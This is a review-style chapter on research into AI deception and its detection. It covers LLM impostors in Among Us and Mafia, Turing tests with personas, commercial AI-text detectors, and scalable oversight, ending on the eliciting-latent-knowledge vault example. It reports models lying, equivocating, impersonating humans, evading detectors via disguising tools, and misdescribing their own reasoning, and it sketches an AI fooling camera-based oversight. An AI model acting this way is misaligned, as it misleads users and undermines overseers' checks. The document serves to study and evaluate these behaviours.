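Impostors in the game Among Us may not need to say anything false to deceive other players. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, sorted what players said in 1,100 games into three kinds of deception. Falsification is stating something untrue. Concealment is leaving out something that matters. Equivocation is misleading people with vague language that is technically true, such as saying that you were somewhere near the storage room earlier but didn't really see what happened.

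Of the utterances counted as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% were falsification and 0.7% were concealment. The rest were missing or impossible to classify.

Equivocation didn't help the impostors much. It made up 93.4% of deceptive utterances in games the speaker's side won and 90.5% in games it lost, a difference that could easily be chance. None of the three kinds of deception predicted who would win.

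Milkowski and Weninger found more equivocation in games with more ejections, and interpreted this as impostors becoming evasive under pressure. But impostors may simply say more of everything in these games, because every ejection requires a meeting and every meeting gives them another chance to speak.

All the players were copies of Llama 3.2, a fairly weak model that may be vague whatever its role. Equivocation was also the most common category for crewmates, who had no secret to protect. Google's Gemini labelled the utterances and agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50, while the human coders agreed with each other on only 73%. But concealment is nearly impossible to detect in a single utterance, because the reader has to know what the speaker left out, so its true share is probably higher than 0.7%.

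How often models lie outright also depends on the set-up. In AmongUs-X, 17.8% of impostors' utterances contained a false alibi when nothing screened them, and 54.6% did when a program rejected clumsy speeches and asked for new ones. Models that rarely lie when left alone may lie much more often when software built around them makes lying easier.

### Reading transcripts of human and machine liars

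All these results compare models with other models, but *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares them with people. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play 35 games of Mafia, each with ten players, two of them mafiosos. Players could speak whenever they liked, as in a group chat. The comparison was with 28 games from an existing collection, in which people recruited online had played by almost the same rules.

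Another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, then read the transcripts, with the players' roles removed, and named two suspects. It read each game several times, first up to the end of day one, then up to the end of day two, and so on:

| | Machine games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafioso | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| The same, guessing at random | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Named both mafiosos | 8.1% | 12.6% |
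| The same, guessing at random | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceived more effectively than the people did, but the evidence is thin. There were 111 readings of machine games and 87 of human ones, and a difference of six percentage points in samples this small could easily be due to chance. The readings also weren't independent, because several came from each game. In the few games that lasted four days, the machine mafiosos were easier to find than the human ones.

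The two sets of transcripts also differed greatly in length. The models wrote 110 words per message on average and the people wrote 6. The models sent nearly four times as many messages, so a game between models came to about 30,000 words and a game between people to about 430. A mafioso might be harder to find in 30,000 words of polite speculation, whether models or people wrote them. The reader was a language model, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have found the machines harder to catch.

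GPT-4 Turbo beat random guessing on both kinds of transcript. It improved as it read more, from 31% on day one to 69% on day three in the machine games. But it was looking for mafiosos, not false statements, and its explanations cited who voted for whom and who tried to redirect suspicion. That skill would not help it find a single false claim in an otherwise ordinary document.

A liar and someone who is honestly mistaken can say the same false thing, and a judge that is good at catching one may miss the other. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found this when they trained probes to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes recognised impostors very well but failed on popular misconceptions, probably because a model that repeats a myth isn't trying to deceive anyone.

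### Which measurements deserve most trust

Mini-Mafia's win counts are the best of these measurements for comparing lying with catching lies. Each model faces the same opponents in both roles, no time limit can decide the game, and the result usually depends on a single judgment. But the game lasts only two rounds, so a liar has little time to build trust and a detector has little time to notice contradictions.

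Recording beliefs before and after a discussion is better in principle because it measures deception directly. AmongUs-X would be more convincing if someone repeated it without the program's lie warnings. Another problem is that, in its check of how accurate the stated probabilities were, only 2% to 6% of the players being judged in games between different models are listed as impostors. The figure should be about 20% or more in games of this size, and it was about 29% in games between copies of the same model. Until someone explains the difference, the claim that players' stated beliefs were accurate in games between different models is doubtful.

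Of these measurements, only the Among Us ratings show deception clearly outgrowing detection. They are also the most likely to be affected by things other than deception, such as time limits, teammates and skill at navigating the map. They are too weak to show that models in general lie better than they detect lies. None of these studies changed how a model was trained, so none can show whether imitation or reinforcement learning caused a gap.

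## Turing tests with human and machine judges

Nearly all the players in those lying games were machines, and none of them had to pass for a person. In a Turing test, the machine's only task is to pass for a person, so the test measures impersonation directly. The judge has to decide whether a person or a machine is answering, which is origin detection rather than verification.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game in close to its standard form. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with two witnesses at once, one a person and the other a machine. Both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to choose between them. The 284 participants, some of them undergraduates and the rest recruited online, took turns as interrogator and witness and played 1,023 games.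 In a later round, the games lasted 15 minutes:

| Machine witness | Chosen over the person, 5 minutes | Chosen over the person, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with a persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
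| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators correctly distinguished GPT-4.5 from a human 27% of the time when it had a persona and 64% of the time when it didn't. Both results fit Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time.

GPT-4.5 with its persona won 73% of its games, whereas a machine that nobody could tell from a person would win 50%. Reversing the interrogators' verdicts on it would have given the right answer 73% of the time, so the conversations contained evidence of who was who, and the interrogators misread it. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people behave, which a machine can match better than a real person does. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also been told to play a particular character.

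This may be why the longer games didn't help. More text makes detection easier only if the judge interprets each piece of evidence correctly more than half the time. If a judge is right about each of 100 independent messages only 40% of the time, the majority of those judgments will nearly always be wrong.

### What the persona adds

The persona was a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture. Jones and Bergen instructed the model to leave out apostrophes and final full stops, use slang such as "ngl" now and then, usually write fewer than five words, and not pretend to know much about the world. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

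The versions without a persona were also attempting deception in the narrow sense. They were told that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given recent news to talk about. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models". But without more guidance, the models were bad at working out what would seem human.

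The same GPT-4.5 model won 36% or 73% of its games depending on a description that people had written and selected, which weakens the claim that imitation training alone produces an impersonator. But a page of instructions can't teach a model how a bored teenager types, so the model must have learned that already, most likely from human text.

Later training may also explain why the models needed the persona. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports that two commercial detectors rated text from base models much more human than text from instruction-tuned versions of the same models. On this view, imitation teaches a model to write in many human voices, later training makes it default to an assistant's voice, and the persona brings back one of the others. Testing this would require putting a base model in the witness's role, which Jones and Bergen didn't do.

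The persona's ignorance was also useful. Interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness human because the witness didn't know something any AI should know. The deliberate arithmetic mistakes that Turing suggested a machine could make would work the same way.

### Imitating one particular person

Convincing a stranger that you are some 19-year-old is easier than convincing someone that you are their friend. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested the harder task with their Personal Imitation Game. The interrogator chats with a target they know and an impersonator trying to pass for the target, then has up to ten minutes to decide which is which.

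The researchers built a system to imitate one of their co-authors. It used a language model, instructions about the author's style and personality, and a tool for searching ten years of the author's private messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues took part. When the system played the target and a friend played the impersonator, interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the real author was the target, they chose the author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds.

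Neither result differs reliably from chance. A result of 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%, so the system's imitation might be nearly perfect or fairly easy to catch. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge this and present the game itself as their main contribution.

The rules also barred the interrogator's most useful kind of question. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the organisers banned questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" A friend could check the answer to that question, which would turn origin detection into verification. The rule makes for a better game, but it means the results don't measure how the system would fare against a suspicious friend.

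Judges who know the person are better at spotting imitation even without such questions. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which machine-written replies fooled strangers far more often than the target's acquaintances. A teacher who knows a student's writing has the same advantage as those acquaintances.

### Machines as judges

In 1996 Stuart Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, in which a machine is the judge. The machine passes if it catches and misses the same impersonators as human judges do, because Watt wanted to know whether machines recognise minds as people do. For checking other models, a judge's accuracy matters more than its resemblance to human judges, because a judge that catches what people miss is better.

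Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, had GPT-4 judge 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test, half of them with human witnesses. GPT-4 correctly classified 36.4% of the witnesses, compared with 64.8% for the original interrogators. It judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 70.9% of the time, and real people only 34.8% of the time.

Here the same model was clearly better at passing as human than at telling humans from machines, as we would expect if training on imitation favours deception over verification. But part of the difficulty was having to judge from a transcript. When Rathi and colleagues gave students the same transcripts, the students were right only 48.6% of the time, though they came from a different population than the original interrogators.

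Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, tested newer judges on 557 pairs of dialogues from the experiments by Jones and Bergen. Each pair comes from one game. The judge reads both conversations and picks the one with the human witness. The human figures below are those of the original interrogators, who could ask their own questions:

| Judge | All 557 pairs | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
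|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference to the score of Claude Opus 4.6, which was 77.6% without any. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did worse with maximum reasoning (58.4%) than with none (63.2%).

The comparison between the last two columns is slightly unfair because the machines without a persona include ELIZA and GPT-4o, the two weakest impersonators, which don't appear in the persona column. But Opus made only 12 mistakes in the 286 pairs without a persona. Even if all 12 were in the 145 pairs with GPT-4.5 or Llama, Opus was right about 92% of the time on those pairs. The persona therefore accounts for most of the drop to 59%.

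The most accurate judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Hager and colleagues used it to score the witness's messages in both conversations and took the higher score as human, which was right 89.4% of the time. The persona hardly affected its accuracy. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) similarly found that adding a persona description did little to fool a trained classifier. So the persona changes the features that people and general-purpose models pay attention to, but leaves other signs that a machine wrote the text.

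GPTZero picked the human over ELIZA in only 59% of 61 pairs, hardly better than guessing, while Opus and GPT-5.5 were right every time. Without the ELIZA pairs, GPTZero's accuracy was about 93%. ELIZA matches keywords and repeats the user's words, which any attentive reader would notice, but it isn't a language model and doesn't leave a language model's statistical traces. Hager and colleagues describe GPTZero as more an LLM detector than an AI detector.

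A small model can also find these traces. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, on labelled pairs from the benchmark. It was right about 78.5% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen, about the same as Opus, which had no such training. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance.

### Newer judges and older impersonators

The best language-model judges were newer than the models they judged, so GPT-4.5 could not have been trained on text by them. Hager and colleagues point out that two of these judges, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, may have been trained on a lot of text by GPT-4.5 and Llama, which would make it easier to recognise. Their training data may even have included the conversations they judged, since Jones and Bergen put the transcripts online.

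The scores of older judges fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 39.9% of the time and a 2023 version of GPT-4 48.3%, while Claude Opus 4.1, released between GPT-4.5 and Opus 4.6, reached about 60%. But general ability also rose over this period and could also explain the trend. Being newer isn't enough by itself, because Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released after all the witnesses, scored 47% at best.

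Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, avoided the age difference between judge and writer by having GPT-4 judge GPT-4's writing and GPT-5 judge GPT-5's. People and models read short stories involving irony, lies or misunderstandings and explained in writing what a character meant. A judge then saw one human answer and one machine answer, and had to pick out the human's in half the trials and the machine's in the rest. The researchers used only correct answers so that a judge couldn't identify the machine by finding a mistake, which makes this an unusually clean test of whether judges can tell human writing from machine writing.

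They measured how well judges told the answers apart with a score called d′. It is zero for guessing and negative for a judge who tends to pick the wrong answer. With the four judgments they collected for each order of a pair, the highest possible score was about 2.6:

| Judge and machine author | Asked to find the machine's answer | Asked to find the human's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judging GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
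| People judging GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |
| People judging GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to identify the machine or the person. This worked for identifying the machine, because GPT-4's answers were longer, but failed for identifying the person. GPT-5 used better clues, such as typing errors in the human answers and dense punctuation in its own.

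Between the two generations, human judges became worse at telling the models from people, and a simple statistical classifier's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 92.5%. Yet the models became much better at spotting their own generation's writing. If the ability to pass as human always grew faster than the ability to detect machine writing, GPT-5 should have been worse at recognising its own answers than GPT-4 was at recognising its own.

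This is the best evidence against that part of the worry, at least for origin detection, but nobody had asked GPT-5 to imitate a person. A persona that called for typing errors and sparse punctuation would have removed two of the clues it relied on. GPT-5 also described its methods inaccurately. For example, it listed greater detail as a sign of a machine, but its choices showed that it treated detail as a sign of a person. Someone learning to spot AI text from its explanations would pick up some wrong rules.

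Other experiments are less favourable to machine judges. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), people and small open models chatted in groups of four for three minutes, and then everyone tried to identify the humans. People were 72% accurate and the models 47%, mainly because the models mistook too many machines for people. Only 17 people took part, and the largest model had about 20 billion parameters. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, nine AI judges averaged 45% accuracy and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, compared with 73% for people. Models that can detect a machine from its punctuation may have far fewer clues in speech.

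### A fair test of the two skills

In a fair test, several models released at about the same time would each play both witness and interrogator. The interrogator would ask its own questions, as in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026), where a model questions another agent to find out whether it is the same kind of model or a different one imitating it. The conversations would be new, so no judge could have seen them in training. The organisers would put as much work into preparing the judge as into preparing the impersonator. In the benchmark by Hager and colleagues, the impersonators had a persona prompt that had beaten other prompts in a contest, while the judges had one short set of instructions.

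A Turing test in which each model judges its own impersonations would measure passing as human and spotting machines on a common scale. A score of 50% would mean that the model did no better than chance at catching itself, and 100% that it always succeeded. If models improve faster at passing than at spotting, the score should fall from one generation to the next. Human witnesses and interrogators should play under the same conditions, to show whether the task has become harder.

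Until someone runs this test, the answer seems to depend on whether the impersonator is trying to seem human. GPT-5 is better at spotting its own ordinary writing than at passing as human with it, though the evidence for this is one experiment with short answers from one company's models. With a good persona, the impersonator has the advantage. GPT-5 beat real people in 59% of its 15-minute games, and GPT-5.5, a newer model from the same company, caught older impersonators with the same persona only 58% of the time. That evidence is also thin, because it comes from a single persona and a judge that couldn't ask questions.

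Even so, the persona probably succeeded because the judges had so little preparation. GPTZero identified about 93% of the language models in the same conversations, even though many of them used the persona, so the conversations contained enough evidence to detect most of them. GPTZero's developers had trained it to detect AI-generated text, whereas GPT-5.5 had only a prompt.

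## AI-text detectors in everyday use

In the Turing tests, GPTZero classified whole conversations. Teachers, editors and admissions officers usually have a single finished document, and many run it through a commercial detector. These programs do origin detection, not verification, and their error rates show how well machine text passes for human in ordinary use and how often honest writers are wrongly accused.

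### How detectors work

Some detectors use the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text. The simplest version calculates the text's average log loss and flags the text if the loss is low, because machines tend to choose likelier words than people do. Researchers often convert the loss to perplexity by raising e to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.3 per token gives a perplexity of about 10, the same as if each token were chosen from ten equally likely options. This method needs no labelled examples, but it mistakes predictable human writing for machine writing.

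The other family consists of classifiers trained on text labelled as human or machine, such as the commercial detector Pangram. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), Pangram's training data pairs human texts with closely matching machine texts. Its developers also find human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and train it on those, a method called hard-negative mining. Abdali, Anarfi and colleagues warned in their 2024 survey of detection methods, *Decoding the AI Pen*, that trained classifiers often do worse on subjects and models missing from their training data.

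Commercial products don't always fit into one family. The research organisation Epoch AI describes GPTZero as relying on perplexity and how much perplexity varies within a text, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* calls GPTZero a trained neural classifier.

### Error rates since 2023

Early detectors were poor. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 in 2023, and none reached 80% accuracy, as Garland (2026) recounts in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*.

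By January 2025, the better detectors caught plain output from familiar models but were less reliable on anything else. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, tested them on batches of 30 human and 30 machine articles. GPTZero caught every article by GPT-4o but only 77% of those by o1-pro, a newly released OpenAI reasoning model. When the researchers tried to make o1-pro's articles seem more human, GPTZero caught 47%. Binoculars, which uses model probabilities, caught 100% of GPT-4o's articles, 60% after those articles were paraphrased, and 7% of the disguised o1-pro articles. Pangram caught at least 90% of every batch.

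Three later tests used newer models. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) matched 1,992 human passages from before 2020 with passages by four models. In mid-2026, Epoch AI used 495 older human passages and had three current models write either from a short prompt or in imitation of a particular author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) pooled 24 public datasets and included general-purpose models as detectors.

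| Test | Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text caught | Imitations of an author caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 97–99% | not tested |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 97–99.8% | not tested |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 63–97% | not tested |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 99% | 89% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 99.7% | 82% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram | 0% | 97% | not tested |
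| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97% | not tested |

(The ranges cover the four models that wrote the text. Each test used different texts, so small differences between tests mean little.)

Leading detectors now almost always catch undisguised AI text. Imitation makes detection harder, particularly in scientific writing, where each detector in Epoch AI's test missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in the style of a scientist. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as catches would raise Pangram's overall detection rate for imitations from 90% to 94%.

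The result for Gemini 4 Carbon is the most relevant to whether passing outgrows checking, because Carbon is a general-purpose model that had only a prompt. On a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues asked 72 models who had written each document's prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. GPT-5.2, from 2025, was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, 94%. Across the 61 models with a score on an index of general ability, the correlation between that score and detection accuracy was 0.94. (This accuracy also covers judgments about who had the ideas.)

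As models became more capable in general, they also became much better at recognising machine-written text. This trend covers 13 companies, whereas GPT-5's success at spotting its own answers could have been a quirk of one company's models. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, but that gives them little reason to exaggerate the performance of Pangram's competitors. As with GPT-5, most of the machine text wasn't written to pass for human.

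### What happens when a new model comes out

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained their own detectors, each set to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

Detectors typically caught 99.9% of a model version's rewrites when trained on rewrites by that same version. When trained only on rewrites by earlier versions from the same company, they caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 versions tested. They caught 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors.

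The detectors also failed on older text. Those trained on text from OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, so newer models aren't necessarily harder to detect. The detectors had learned patterns in the text of particular models, and those patterns change from version to version.

One remedy is to run a detector for every version and flag any text that at least one of them classifies as AI-written. This caught nearly all the AI-written texts but also flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged under 1% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

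Pangram had the same difficulty. It flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed between 6.5% (GPT-5) and 80% (Muse-Glimmer) of each model's rewrites, with no significant trend by release date. These were rewrites of human work, which may explain why Pangram missed more of them than of the fully machine-written text in the table.

### Edited and disguised text

Many people write their own draft and have a model improve the wording. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash do this to 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the 306 unedited abstracts from 2013–15. Karr and colleagues call these light edits, but they asked Gemini for better prose and allowed full rewriting, so the detectors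 could flag far fewer abstracts if the model corrected only grammar.

Whether these flags are errors depends on the rule the detector is used to enforce. A model chose many of the words, but the ideas were the author's. Desai and colleagues asked models about ideas and prose separately, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the source of the ideas 97% of the time. If models are as accurate on schoolwork, a school could permit help with wording and still object to borrowed ideas.

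Some people instead use commercial tools that disguise machine text. In the 2025 test by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages rewritten by one such tool, while GPTZero missed about half or more. In the 2026 test by Karr and colleagues, a different tool got more than 96% of machine rewrites past both detectors. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the disguised abstracts kept their meaning. Even so, text edited openly with a model was far more likely to be flagged than disguised text.

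### Why assistants stand out more than base models

If imitation makes text hard to detect, base models should be the hardest to detect, because imitation is their only training. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* tested this by having the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B continue human texts from their first sentence. GPTZero gave the base model's continuations an average 97% probability of being human, and Pangram gave them 99%. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 30% and 17%. *SPADE* (2026) reports a similar gap for its own detector, which had an average AUROC of 0.94 on instruction-tuned models from three families and 0.78 on their base versions.

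Later training probably causes this gap by moving the model away from the average human style. Raters prefer kinds of answers that people don't usually write themselves. *ReMoDetect* (2024) found that a reward model gave higher scores to text by assistants than to text by people, so a high enough score suggests that a machine wrote the text. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) builds a detector from the difference between an instruction-tuned model and its base version, so it directly measures the effect of later training.

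Assistants from different companies also have distinct styles. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5, without a list of candidates, named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The three best detectors in that test attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. This is consistent with Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained on Claude's output. Imitation helps a model pass for the source it imitates, but if that source is another assistant, the text still looks machine-written.

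Training an assistant further to imitate people seems to reverse the effect. *When Detection Fails* (2025) reports that an assistant given further training on human social media posts became harder for both people and classifiers to detect.

The evidence is mixed. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measured 24 features of style in four pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In no pair did the two versions differ significantly in how far they were from human writing. Commercial detectors may rely on other features.

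Text from base models also contains detectable traces. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) trained a detector on text from several versions of a model, including the base version. The detector was about 97% accurate on text from the base model and 100% accurate on text from some of the other versions. Commercial detectors may miss base-model text mainly because their training data contains little of it. The detector's accuracy weakens the premise that imitation leads to indistinguishable text, at least for current base models.

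### Frequent chatbot users as detectors

Some people can recognise the assistant style without software. In an experiment by Russell and colleagues, four people who never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of machine articles and wrongly flagged 52% of human ones, which is close to guessing. Five people who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Across all five batches, their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, and paraphrasing didn't help machine articles avoid detection.

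The frequent users knew which words and sentence patterns chatbots overuse. The others treated any fancy word or neutral tone as suspicious and wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines.

Five people are too few to establish how well frequent users detect AI text in general, and one of them caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles. Professional readers can do much worse. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers to rate how likely AI was to have written each of 100 application essays. Their ratings had an AUROC of 0.70 against GPTZero's classifications.

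### How many accusations are correct

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. But an accused student cares about the share of flagged texts that humans wrote, which also depends on how common machine writing is.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 essays are machine-written, and a detector flags 90 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so about 91% of the flagged essays are machine-written. With a rate of 5%, it flags 45 human essays, and the share falls to 67%. The share is lower still when machine-written essays are rarer. In an example from Schnell, 1% of essays are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, but only 16% of the essays it flags are machine-written.

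Schnell also warns against reading "98% AI-generated" as a 98% probability that a machine wrote the essay. The number might be the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a score calibrated on a collection of texts, half of them machine-written.

By this calculation, human suspicion is less reliable than the best software. According to GPTZero, about 68% of the essays that the admissions officers thought were probably AI-written actually were. Half the essays in that experiment were AI-written, and if only 10% had been, about 19% of the officers' suspicions would have been correct.

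Small error rates also add up. At a false positive rate of 1%, a student who submits 40 honest essays over a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that wrongly flags one essay is likely to flag others in the same style. In that case, false accusations fall repeatedly on a smaller group of students.

### Who gets wrongly accused

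The best-known false positives involve people writing in a second language. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. Those 18 had low perplexity, probably because the writers used a narrower range of words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

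Garland argues that better detectors cannot fully solve this problem, because students write differently and a detector has no information about how each one writes. Garland applies the limit from total variation distance (TV) to each student separately. If the TV between a student's writing and the machine's is 0.05, a detector that catches 80% of machine essays must also flag at least 75% of the essays that student wrote honestly. If 10% of students write that much like the machine, the average false positive rate is at least 7.5%, or 750 false accusations among 10,000 honest students. If a university caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, its detector can catch at most 6% of machine essays.

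The mathematics is correct, but nobody has measured how many students write that much like a machine. Garland chose the 10% to illustrate the high error rates in older studies. The same formula can be used in reverse, with newer results, to put an upper limit on the share of such writers. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of machine texts and flagged 0.01% of human ones. With the same limit of 0.05, at most about one writer in 9,000 in that collection could have written that much like the machine. The collection isn't a random sample of students, and the share would be higher if the machine were imitating student writing.

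Evidence from real applicants also suggests that the bias against second-language writers has shrunk. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays submitted to a US master's programme before ChatGPT's release, when people wrote practically all of them. It flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, with no evidence of a higher rate for international applicants. Pangram flagged at least one essay from 0.3% of applicants. Older or cheaper detectors may still be biased.

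Karr and colleagues raise a similar concern about academic fields. Pangram flagged 27% of unedited theology abstracts from 2023–25 and 2% of those in chemistry, but none from 2013–15 in any field. Greater use of AI by theologians seems a likelier explanation than a style that happens to resemble AI text, because that style should have led Pangram to flag some of their older abstracts too. However, writing styles could also have changed.

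Garland recommends collecting evidence beyond a single document, such as drafts, an oral defence or a profile of each student's earlier writing. Frontier models can already recognise some writers, but only those whose work probably appears often in their training data. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 identified none of 91 stories by unfamiliar authors. A university would therefore have to give the model samples of its students' writing.

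### What field evidence leaves out

In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of the applicants that Isley and colleagues studied, even though the programme banned AI. Essays from before ChatGPT show how often the detector wrongly flags human writing, but nobody knows how many machine-written essays it misses, so the 56% is probably an underestimate.

The share of texts that a detector flags is

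F = pβ + (1 − p)α,

where p is the share that machines wrote, β the share of those that the detector catches, and α its false positive rate. Old essays give an estimate of α, but β changes with every new model and disguise. Suppose half of all essays are machine-written, α is near zero, and a new model cuts β from 95% to 20%. The flagged share falls from about 48% to 10%, and it looks as if students have stopped cheating.

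Running a second detector helps only a little. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled as AI. Nobody can say which detector was right without knowing who wrote the articles. Institutions still act on detector results. Nakajima and Mizuno report that one track of a leading AI conference used Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) without review.

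### Whether either side is winning

Controlled tests, in which researchers know who wrote each text, are better evidence of a trend. False positives by the leading detectors have fallen sharply since 2023, and ordinary assistant text has become easier to detect, even for general-purpose models. Probability-based detectors have fallen behind. On the test set of *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), two older ones performed close to chance. A new one, which compares a word's probability given all the preceding text with its probability given only the previous token, reached an AUROC of 0.87 but caught only 62% of machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 5%.

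AI-text detectors repeatedly lose and regain the advantage. Text from a new disguising tool, or from a new model with an unfamiliar vocabulary, gets past them until their developers retrain them.

Detectors' progress on ordinary text also depends on how AI companies choose to train their assistants. They train them to be useful and pleasant to read, which produces a recognisable style. Detection would probably be harder if companies trained their models to write like ordinary people, judging by how commercial detectors perform on base models.

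## Using AI to check AI

A detector can show that a machine wrote a proof or a program, but someone still has to check whether the work is correct, and people are finding this harder to do alone. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work, a person needs most of a working day to check a 27-hour task.

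Besides the problem of time, people may be far less intelligent than the system they supervise. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares this to a five-year-old supervising an adult. A common proposal, called scalable oversight, is to have models that people trust check models that they don't. This works only if the checking model reports its findings to people.

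### Answering as a human would

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why ordinary training might not produce such a model. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose video will look good to people. In some of the videos the diamond is really there, but in others a convincing fake has replaced it or somebody has tampered with the camera. People can't see the difference, but an AI that predicts the video correctly has presumably worked out what happened, so they would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

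Developers could add a component that answers such questions, a "reporter", and train it on videos that people have labelled. This training could produce either of two reporters:

- **The direct translator** takes what the AI has worked out about the vault and puts it into words.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

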